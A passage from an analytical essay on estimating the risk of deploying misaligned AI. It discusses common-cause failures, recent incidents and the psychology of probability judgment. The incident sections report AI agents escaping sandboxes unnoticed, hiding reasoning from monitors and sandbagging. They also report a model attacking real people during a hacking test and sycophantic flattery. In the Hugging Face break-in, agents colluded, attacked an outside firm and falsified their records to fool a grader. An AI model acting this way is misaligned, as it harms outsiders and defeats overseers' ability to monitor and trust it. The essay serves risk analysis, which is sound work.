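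Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The plain average of the two results is about one in two million, 500 times the study's figure. It is the same kind of average as in the example of the racing and calm worlds, with each model weighted by the probability that it is right. Even with only a 10% chance that the common-cause model is right, the average is about one in ten million, still 100 times the study's figure. The possibility of a common cause dominates the answer because failure is so much more likely if there is one.

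The study's error for the whole shutdown system was probably much smaller. NRC staff counted one failure of such a system in 659 reactor-years, and from this Lewis and colleagues calculated that the system had about a 6 in 100,000 chance of failing when needed. That is four to five times the study's estimate.

The reviewers couldn't tell whether the study's estimate of the chance of a core melt was too high or too low. The study had handled common causes badly, which may have made the estimate too low, but it had also given operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency, as they did at Browns Ferry, which made the estimate too high. The reviewers were sure only that the study had understated its uncertainty. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which set their findings beside earlier reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute, argued that the study's results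 were most likely too pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four. The NRC withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary, but Lewis and colleagues still thought the basic method was sound and recommended using it more widely.

When evidence was thin, the reviewers preferred a range to a single number. For AI deployment, this would mean reporting 0.31 and 0.845 for the two worlds, with the reasons for thinking each one likely, and giving less weight to the average of 0.58.

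Engineers often account for common causes with the *beta-factor method*. They assume that a fraction of a part's failures, called beta, come from a shared cause that also disables all the similar parts, and that the rest are independent. In the control-rod example, the model with a common cause has a beta of 1%.

The method works for AI tests as well. Suppose a company runs two tests for misalignment, each of which misses 20% of dangerous systems. If the misses are independent, only 4% of dangerous systems get past both. But suppose half of each test's misses have a shared cause, such as the system recognising that it is being tested. Then 10% of dangerous systems get past both tests for that reason, and independent misses add about one percentage point, so h is about 11%. A third test of the same kind would lower h only to about 10%, and more tests couldn't lower it below 10% unless some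 of them were unaffected by the shared cause.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same argument about methods of making AI safe. If ten methods each have a 10% chance of failing, and one working method is enough, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together.

Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them, to see how far real methods share weaknesses. At least four of the methods could fail if systems start pretending to be aligned early in training, and at least four could fail if capability jumps suddenly. Nearly all are vulnerable if a system behaves well in training but applies the wrong lesson in new situations. The analysis, which Dung and Mai call exploratory, shows which weaknesses the methods share but not how often they would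 fail together, so it can't be used to estimate beta.

Dung and Mai's comparison also shows how competition could lead to hidden misalignment by affecting which methods companies choose. Three methods share almost all their weaknesses: training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. These methods are also cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train AI. The two methods with the fewest weaknesses are expensive. One is to build an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own, and the other is to have people break each hard task into smaller ones for weaker systems to solve. Dung and Mai doubt that private companies would pay for either, because the companies might fall behind their competitors. A race could therefore leave companies with several safeguards that all fail under the same conditions.

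Dung and Mai suggest combining two methods with different weaknesses, which may provide variety with fewer resources. In one, AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. In the other, researchers find and adjust a system's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Together these would cover almost all seven conditions, but nobody yet knows whether they are compatible or whether debate works in practice.

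Lewis and colleagues thought the main protection against common-cause failures had to come from dealing with the events that start them, such as fires, earthquakes and human error. In AI deployment, the nearest equivalent to these events is competition. A second testing team adds little protection if both teams have to rush to meet the same launch date, and a manager afraid of missing it may override them anyway. Delaying the launch gives both teams more time and makes it easier for the manager to listen to them.

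## What do recent cases show about detection and about responses to warnings?

Nobody can directly measure h, the chance that misalignment goes unrecognised, or b, the chance of deployment once people recognise the danger. No company has reported having to decide what to do with an AI system that was trying to take power from people, so the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns milder faults, such as flattering users, cheating on tests and breaking into other people's computers. These cases help us estimate h by showing what tests miss, and b by showing how companies respond to warnings.

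### Looking for a planted fault

In March 2025, Anthropic published an experiment that tested whether people could find a fault deliberately planted in a language model. Its researchers trained the model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the automated system that rates a model's answers during training, even by exploiting that system's errors. Four teams who didn't know the objective then examined the model for anything worrying. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer can, and failed to find it.

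One failure among four teams does not establish that h is one in four, because all the teams examined the same model and knew they were taking part in an audit. The researchers had also introduced the fault through training data that three of the teams could read, whereas a fault that arises by accident may leave no such evidence. The experiment is better evidence about how access affects detection. A regulator or journalist who can only chat with a model has the same kind of access as the team that failed.

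In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published a similar game that tested ten methods for detecting *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The results were mixed, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers. One tool for reading a model's internal workings found suspicious signs but couldn't reliably avoid false alarms, and some kinds of extra training failed to bring out the abilities the models were holding back. The researchers had built the sandbagging into the models. Sandbagging that arises naturally could be harder to detect, or easier if the model writes out its strategy.

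False alarms matter for b as well as h. If a detector often flags aligned models as misaligned, managers will have good reason to doubt it when it flags a model that really is misaligned.

### Models that suspect a test

Planted faults are useful partly because the model usually isn't trying to outwit the people looking for them. Newer models pay more attention to whether they are being tested. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests AISI published in December, in 96% of runs a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

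A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would, just as a shop assistant might wonder whether every customer is a mystery shopper and still treat them all equally well. h depends on whether the model would behave differently if it felt sure that nobody was testing it, and the 96% figure doesn't show that.

In Anthropic's own audit, investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then scored how far the model's suspicion that it was being tested shaped a concrete choice. By this measure, suspicion shaped a choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how large the effect on behaviour was, or even its direction.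 Test results are too reassuring if suspicion makes a model behave better, and too alarming if the model takes more risks because it thinks nothing is real.

These figures aren't comparable with older ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites 29% for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, but that is the share of transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test. The two figures therefore don't show that awareness rose from 29% to 96%. The rise to 43% is more informative because Anthropic used the same method for all four models.

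Even a moderate effect could make tests much less useful. In the earlier example, passing a test lowered the chance that a system was misaligned from 30% to 22%. If half of the misaligned systems recognised the test and behaved well because of it, a pass would lower the chance only to about 28%.

An incident in July 2026 shows that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can also be dangerous. AISI gave another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, as was their standard practice, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real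 people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). No one came to harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

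Mythos 5 attacked real people while reasoning that it was in a simulation, which weakens the excuse that a model that misbehaves in a test is only playing along. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A company that followed this advice would classify fewer ambiguous results as harmless.

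### Watching models at work

Companies test models for problems before launch and also monitor them while they work, often by having a second AI system review the first one's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well monitors can catch problems in a system, and finds that several of the properties it depends on are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

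In one experiment, researchers told models to try to escape from a simulated *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every case in which escaping required the most complicated actions.

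Another experiment measured how much models can work out without writing anything down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the previous best model. The more a model can work out this way, the less a monitor that reads its written reasoning can check. The models were also better than their predecessors at leaving a specified subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

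None of these numbers is an estimate of h, because the researchers instructed the models to escape or to leave things out. The results show what models can do, not what they tend to do. 凤凰网 notes that AISI has no figures on how often models make such omissions in ordinary use. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, suggests that models may be getting safer even as they get harder to monitor. If so, misalignment would become rarer, but a larger share of it would go unnoticed.

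The trend in these results is better evidence about future systems than any single score, which will change with the next model. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also reported that their latest models are harder to monitor. But the trend is based on only a few models, and the newest one in AISI's sandbox experiment, which AISI identifies only by a code name, scored 32%, well below Mythos 5.2.

Failures of detection are probably better evidence about future systems than successes are. If testers can't find a fault in a model that is hardly trying to hide it, they have little reason to expect to find one in a cleverer model that is trying. But finding faults in today's models doesn't show that the same methods would work on a system that understood those methods. So this evidence can more easily justify raising h for future systems than lowering it.

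### A flattering chatbot

The best-documented case of a company going ahead despite its testers' unease is OpenAI's release of an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*. It tried to please people by praising them, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released.

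Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally showed good results, but none of the tests it required for a launch tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who had tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, thought its behaviour was slightly off. They were more worried about a change in tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nobody explicitly named it as the problem.

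OpenAI then had to choose between the testers' impressions and the numbers. It launched the update because users liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial then used similar ratings to judge the result, so it had the same weakness as the training. A model that has learned to please people will tend to do well in such a trial because of that fault. The testers' impressions didn't have this weakness, so they were more valuable than their vagueness suggested.

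By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI acted quickly. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. It then added tests for sycophancy and said it would block launches over behavioural problems such as deception, even if the only evidence was indirect or based on testers' judgment.

That response to a mild fault is reassuring, but it depended on being able to withdraw the model. The flattery did some harm over a few days and then stopped. The same sequence would be much less reassuring if the system had used those days to make itself hard to remove.

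### Warnings that changed a decision

Anthropic received a blunter warning the same spring from Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI systems for deception. Apollo found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived so often when deception served its goals that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company.

Anthropic trained the model further, released a later version in May 2025, and published Apollo's advice alongside its own results. It attributed much of the behaviour to the early version's readiness to follow extreme instructions, and said the further training had reduced this readiness. So the warning changed what Anthropic released. Whether it made the model safe depends on whether the training removed the cause of the deception or only the signs of it, and a better score afterwards could result from either.

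Companies can also find a fault, publish it and deploy the model anyway. In its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal states indicated it knew it was breaking the rules. Anthropic judged the model's behaviour better than that of nearly all earlier Claude models and of other developers' models. The same assessment covers Fable 5, which Anthropic released generally with extra safeguards. Deploying a model with a known fault is not obviously reckless when it is better than the alternatives, but it is still a decision to deploy after recognising the fault.

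OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite reporting that the model's reasoning was significantly harder to monitor than before. The model also met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's published assessment. Being hard to monitor is not a sign of misalignment, so OpenAI did not ignore misalignment by releasing the model. But a company that knowingly accepts poorer monitoring also accepts a higher chance of missing misalignment later, which raises h.

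A company can also raise h by skipping an outside test, because problems the test would have found may then go undetected, leaving no warning to ignore. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had released that model without giving it to AISI, the first time it had done so. AISI did test the next version, Mythos 5.2, before its release.

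If a company withholds a model to keep an ability out of general use, its restraint may not achieve much for long, because a rival may release a model with a similar ability. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from public release in 2026. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes some worrying behaviour by the model. Anthropic was fairly confident that this behaviour came from trying to finish users' tasks by unwanted means and not from a hidden goal. OpenAI then released GPT-5.5, which appeared to be nearly as good at carrying out cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

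Developers have anticipated this problem in their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards the company requires for dangerous abilities, lets it adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic included a similar provision in its equivalent policy that year, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

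These provisions make b depend partly on what rivals do, even for a company that follows its own rules exactly, though their conditions mean that a company can't simply copy the least careful one.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Detection and response both failed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for METR, the AI testing group, and wrote the fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

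OpenAI was running a hacking test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered one another in the process. About 1,200 agents ended up on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack.

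The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers that the test asked for. But they thought that an automated grader would also check how they had got them, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about the grader. OpenAI's grader made no such check.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway because they expected it to help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part, although OpenAI found others that declined. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that the investigators examined contained falsified records of what an agent had done. These falsifications were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the grader, not people. But the investigators couldn't rule out that they had missed more extensive falsification,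 which matters because people rely on such records to find out what went wrong.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. Axios reported that in late June, staff decided an alert didn't justify stopping the evaluation. On July 5, the company opened a security incident after the agents overloaded an internal service. It repaired the service and restarted the tests, but OpenAI says the message board's existence and significance weren't apparent to the leaders handling the incident.

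OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems on July 11. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI did not connect it to its agents until July 20. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists OpenAI's ignorance of the attack among the main findings.

The agents' misbehaviour went unrecognised although they wrote about it openly in their reasoning. OpenAI already had monitors that read reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. OpenAI also found that the same kind of model was over 100 times less likely to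 compromise computer systems when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. So the test conditions contributed heavily to both the misbehaviour and the failure to notice it. Here h was high more because of how OpenAI had used its tools than because the tools couldn't find the problem.

OpenAI's response was substantial. It called the incident a "warning shot", locked away the model mainly responsible and paused one stage of training for its latest models intended for release. At the end of August, its largest planned run for that stage was still on hold. It also began requiring monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they must now pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when the evaluation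 continued unless someone decided that it had to stop.

AISI also stopped leaving internet access on by default in its hacking tests after its own incident with Mythos 5. Anthropic searched its records of cybersecurity evaluations for signs that models had reached the internet, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that this search flagged. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. In all four, Claude was running in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

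The METR investigation has limits. OpenAI agreed to seven questions, set the dates the inquiry would cover, and could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators said they had noted any important removals. The investigators couldn't run the main model. They also had to use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to read most of the transcripts, and found that it sometimes understated how deceptive an agent had been. Some LessWrong readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that such an inquiry shouldn't be called independent. These limits are less serious for establishing the sequence of events than for judging how common such behaviour is and how it arose in training. Those last two questions are more important for estimating h, and both were outside the agreed scope.

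### Sorting the cases

To classify these cases consistently, we need a fixed standard for recognition. Suppose that people recognise a fault if they think the system more likely than not has it. A case can then be both hidden and ignored if people see evidence of the fault but give it too little weight.

| Case | What the people deciding knew | What they did | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Tests looked good, but some testers felt uneasy | Launched it, then withdrew it | Both |
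| Early Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Outside testers advised against deployment | Retrained it and released a later version | Neither |
| Recklessness in Mythos 5, 2026 | Their own tests had found it | Released a version with extra safeguards | Ignored |
| AISI hacking test, July 2026 | They didn't foresee attacks on real people | Ran the test with internet access | Hidden |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Some staff saw signs that leaders didn't understand | Continued and later restarted the tests | Both |
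| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | It was harder to monitor | Released it | Neither |

Mythos 5 counts as a case of ignored warnings because the term covers people who accept a risk as well as those who dismiss it. "Ignored" may sound harsh, since Anthropic studied the fault and added safeguards. The two incidents in July are only partly about deployment, because AISI and OpenAI were running tests and neither intended to give a model influence over outsiders.

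The Hugging Face case counts as "both" for a different reason than GPT-4o does. With GPT-4o, the decision-makers heard the warning and underrated it. In the Hugging Face case, at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the evidence was split among different people. The staff who kept the evaluation running in June had an alert, while the leaders who restarted the tests in July lacked findings that another team had made in May. A better detector wouldn't have solved the leaders' problem, because someone had already detected the message board.

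Calculating h and b requires putting each decision in only one group. By the standard used here, GPT-4o and the July decision at OpenAI both count as unrecognised. That leaves two cases in the table in which a developer clearly recognised a model's misalignment before release. Anthropic held back one of these models and released the other in a more restricted form.

### Why these cases can't give base rates

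Two cases are far too few to show that b is about one half, and even 200 cases collected in the same way wouldn't give a reliable estimate, because people hear about some kinds of case much more often than others.

Suppose companies receive 100 warnings, heed 80 and ignore 20. Half of the ignored warnings lead to incidents that become public, while companies publish only 5% of the warnings they heed. Outsiders then see 10 ignored warnings and 4 heeded ones, and conclude that companies ignore 71% of warnings when the real figure is 20%. Outsiders could also underestimate this share, because companies like to publicise their caution and an ignored warning that leads to no visible harm may never become public.

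The difficulty is worse for h. The list includes only cases of hidden misalignment that somebody eventually found, so it gives no measure of the share of faults that people miss. More thorough searching would make the list longer even if models behaved no worse. When AISI counted attempts by models to cheat on its tests, it called the results lower-bound estimates because its monitor may have missed some.

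Early reports can also mislead readers about how serious a case is. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the METR investigators recalls reading that the agents had left notes for each other and thinking this might be a garbled account of something routine. The transcripts showed over a thousand agents organising themselves into teams. An outsider who classified the incident from the first news stories might well have judged it trivial.

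Large counts can be misleading too. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a few underlying models and influenced one another, so they were not 700 independent cases. Anthropic's four incidents also had a common cause, since they all came from one partner's tests.

The figure of 9 runs in 43 avoids some of these problems because AISI also reported the runs in which nothing went wrong. But it applies to one model doing one kind of task with safeguards off, so it can't be used as the general rate at which AI systems attack strangers.

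METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major companies. Logs would help most if they also included false alarms and the launches that companies delayed or cancelled, since these cases belong in the denominator of b.

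Even complete logs would cover only decisions about flattery, cheating and hacking. A company that thought a model might kill everyone would have a much stronger reason to stop than OpenAI had in April 2025, but it might also have more to gain from going ahead and less time to decide. The cases show that companies sometimes stop when warned and sometimes don't, which leaves a wide range of possible values for b.

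## Does listing more routes lead people to give higher probabilities?

Recent cases leave such a wide range of possible values for h and b that anyone estimating the risk has to rely heavily on judgment, which can depend on how a question is worded. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly by asking about ordinary matters such as car trouble and illness. Listing the ways an event could happen often makes people think it is more likely, but some lists have no effect and others make the event seem less likely.

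### A car that won't start

In *Fault Trees* (2012, a reprint of a 1978 paper), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how people use a fault tree for a car that won't start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment, in which students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many delays each cause produced. One group saw six named causes and a category called "all other problems". Two other groups saw shorter trees, each with three of the named causes removed. The instructions warned all three groups that the named causes were probably incomplete.

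| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | First short tree (29) | Second short tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |

The three causes missing from the first short tree accounted for 39% of delays in the full tree. If students had fully allowed for them, "all other problems" would have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. The students gave most of the missing share to the causes they could still see. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did only a little better. Those who saw a short tree gave 21.5% to "all other problems", but the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied 44.1%.

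The students may have assumed that a diagram from researchers would include everything important. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* tested this by varying the story that came with the diagram. It attributed the error mainly to people's failure to think of the missing causes, and none of it to such trust. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about a subject still made the error, but a smaller one.

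In a further study by Fischhoff and colleagues, which is closer to the question about AI, people who saw a short fault tree rated a car's overall chance of failing to start lower than people who saw the full tree did. By analogy, a reader who has heard only about hidden misalignment might give the deployment step too low a probability, and might raise it after also hearing about ignored warnings.

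People also attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems when the tree showed them as two branches instead of one. Adding detail without creating new branches had little effect. Readers might therefore give hidden misalignment more weight if it were split into "the system deceives its testers" and "the tests miss the situations that matter", even though the split adds nothing new.

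A list can have this effect even when it is meant to reassure people. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who goes through the ways buried nuclear waste could leak and explains why each is improbable. The audience may come away thinking mainly about how many ways the waste could leak.

People who saw different trees gave inconsistent answers, but the experiment doesn't show which answers were closer to the truth. The 46.8% came from other students' estimates, not from repair records. The full tree may have led people to overweight its rarer causes, just as the short trees led people to underweight the missing ones.

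### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in 1994. According to *Support Theory* (1994), people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the formula. If exactly one of two descriptions, A and B, is true, the judged probability of A is

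P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Here s(A) is the *support* for A, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The theory adds an assumption about what happens when someone divides an event H into parts H₁ and H₂ that can't both occur:

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂).

So "homicide" gets no more support than "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", which covers the same deaths. Naming the parts, which psychologists call *unpacking*, may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or make those they already had in mind seem more important.

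To apply the formula to the deployment step with invented numbers, suppose that "the company deploys the dangerous system" has a support of 3, which rises to 5 when the two routes are named. "The company holds the system back" has a support of 7, which rises to 12 if someone names ways it could happen, such as a failed test, a worried manager or a regulator's order.

| What the question spells out | Support for deployment | Support for holding back | Judged probability of deployment |
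|---|---|---|---|
| Neither outcome | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| Only the routes to deployment | 5 | 7 | 42% |
| Only the ways of holding back | 3 | 12 | 20% |
| Both | 5 | 12 | 29% |

Sceptics can therefore use the same effect to lower an estimate by listing everything that might stop a launch. With these numbers, describing both outcomes in similar detail brings the estimate almost back to where it started, though the two effects may not cancel out in other cases.

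One objection is that people may take a researcher's question about a possibility as a hint that it is worth taking seriously. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Everyone could see that the number was random, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

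### Doctors and their patients

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the same pattern when they described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half the doctors gave probabilities for two named illnesses and "none of the above". The other half had three more illnesses on their list, including appendicitis. The first group gave "none of the above" 50%, while the second gave the three added illnesses and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

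The longer list may have improved these judgments, since a doctor who forgets about appendicitis should raise the estimate when reminded of it. This explanation doesn't work for a second experiment, in which 52 expert doctors in Tel Aviv each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes for a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
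| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these outcomes will happen, so the true probabilities add up to 100%. The doctors already knew that patients can live for five years or for fifteen, but focusing on one range seems to have made them think less about the others. Redelmeier and colleagues also compared the estimates with published death rates and found that all four groups had guessed too high.

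The excess disappeared when there were only two outcomes. One group of medical students put the same patient's chance of surviving his hospital stay at 78% on average, and another group put his chance of dying during it at 21%, for a total of 99%.

We can use this difference to check the two-route argument. Developers either recognise a system's misalignment or they don't, so if separate groups of people judge these two possibilities, their probabilities should add up to about 100%. But if we count the routes separately, a dangerous system has three possible outcomes. Developers can deploy it without recognising the misalignment, deploy it despite recognising the misalignment, or hold it back. If people judge these one at a time, support theory predicts a total above 100%. Someone who takes probabilities for the first two from separate discussions and adds them could then overestimate the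 chance of deployment, even though it is correct to add the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes.

New evidence can make the excess larger. Koehler and colleagues told 115 Stanford students and staff that an imaginary student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. They named a course the student had taken and asked for the probability of each major. The probabilities added up to more than 100% for all but 7 participants. The total was higher when the course was statistics or Western civilisation, which seem related to all four subjects, than when it was modern physics or French literature.

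If a student takes a course that fits every major equally well, that is no reason to raise the probability of every major, because only one can be right. People who raise them all could make the same mistake with news about AI. The Hugging Face break-in involved both agents that escaped notice and alerts that didn't stop the test. After reading about it, someone might reasonably think a dangerous launch is more likely, but they might also raise the probability of each route without asking how much of the increase has to come out of the probability that the system is held back.

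### Lists that lower an estimate

Later research found that unpacking can have the opposite effect. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) compared questions about a category with questions that also named a few examples. Naming typical examples made no difference, but naming atypical ones lowered people's estimates. For instance, people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" was less likely than death from "a disease".

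In an earlier experiment, reported in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) asked 162 British and American students several questions about probability. One question described Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves stuffed animals. Some students estimated the probability that she hates some types of pets, while others estimated the probability that she hates "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". Across the questions, the average estimate was 56% with no example, 57% with a likely example such as tarantulas, and 45% with an unlikely one such as horses.

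Hating horses is one way of hating some type of pet, so mentioning it can't make the event less probable. The students seem to have judged the event by how well the named example fitted it. Having the unlikely example in mind wasn't enough to lower the estimate, since students who had studied a list of words that included it, but whose question didn't mention it, gave an average of 55%.

Different examples of ignored warnings could move people's estimates in different directions. "The company knows that the system may kill everyone and launches it anyway" sounds like something almost no company would do, so adding it to a question about deployment could make deployment seem less likely. "The company gets an ambiguous test result and decides that it can't delay the launch" sounds much more ordinary and might raise the estimate.

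The comparison isn't exact, because these questions named one or a few examples and grouped the rest under "some other". The two routes together cover every possible launch of a dangerous system, so they leave no unnamed remainder. An argument that lists particular motives, such as greed or national rivalry, and then adds "or some other reason" is closer to the experiments.

How much the examples differ from one another also matters. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai tested this in four experiments with 1,115 participants, reported in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*. One question concerned the chance that an Italian businessman would travel to a European city in the next month. Overall, people gave higher probabilities when the questions named varied examples, such as Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki, than similar ones, such as Warsaw, Budapest and Prague. The researchers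 had expected this because varied examples may bring more of the category to mind. Ignorance and recklessness are very different failures, so naming both may raise probability estimates more than naming two kinds of ignorance would.

The effect may also depend on what people already know. In six studies, *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) found that spelling out an event's details often made it seem less likely, especially if people could already think of those details easily. Their explanation is that the longer description makes the event feel complicated, which people take as a sign that it is improbable. A newcomer who has never considered why anyone would deploy a dangerous system might therefore raise their estimate after hearing the two routes, while an AI safety researcher who knows both well might leave theirs unchanged or even lower it.

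### People also underestimate "or"

There is evidence that people underestimate disjunctions before anyone lists the parts, so an increase after seeing the list is not necessarily an error. Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between a bet on a single event and a bet on a combination of events. *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) reports that their judgments of the combination stayed too close to the probability of its parts, so they overestimated conjunctions and underestimated disjunctions.

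This can mislead someone betting on marbles. Suppose 10% of the marbles in a bag are red and you draw seven times, putting the marble back each time. The chance of drawing at least one red marble is 1 − 0.9^7, or 52%. Someone whose guess stays close to 10% would rather bet on a coin landing heads, which is slightly less likely. If 90% of the marbles are red, the chance of drawing red seven times in a row is only 48%, but someone whose guess stays close to 90% would bet on that rather than the coin.

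Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two alone. Participants seemed to be averaging the two parts, and they hadn't misread "or" as "one but not both". In the example where hidden misalignment contributed 0.45 to the chance of deployment and ignored warnings contributed 0.15, averaging gives 0.30, half the correct total of 0.60.

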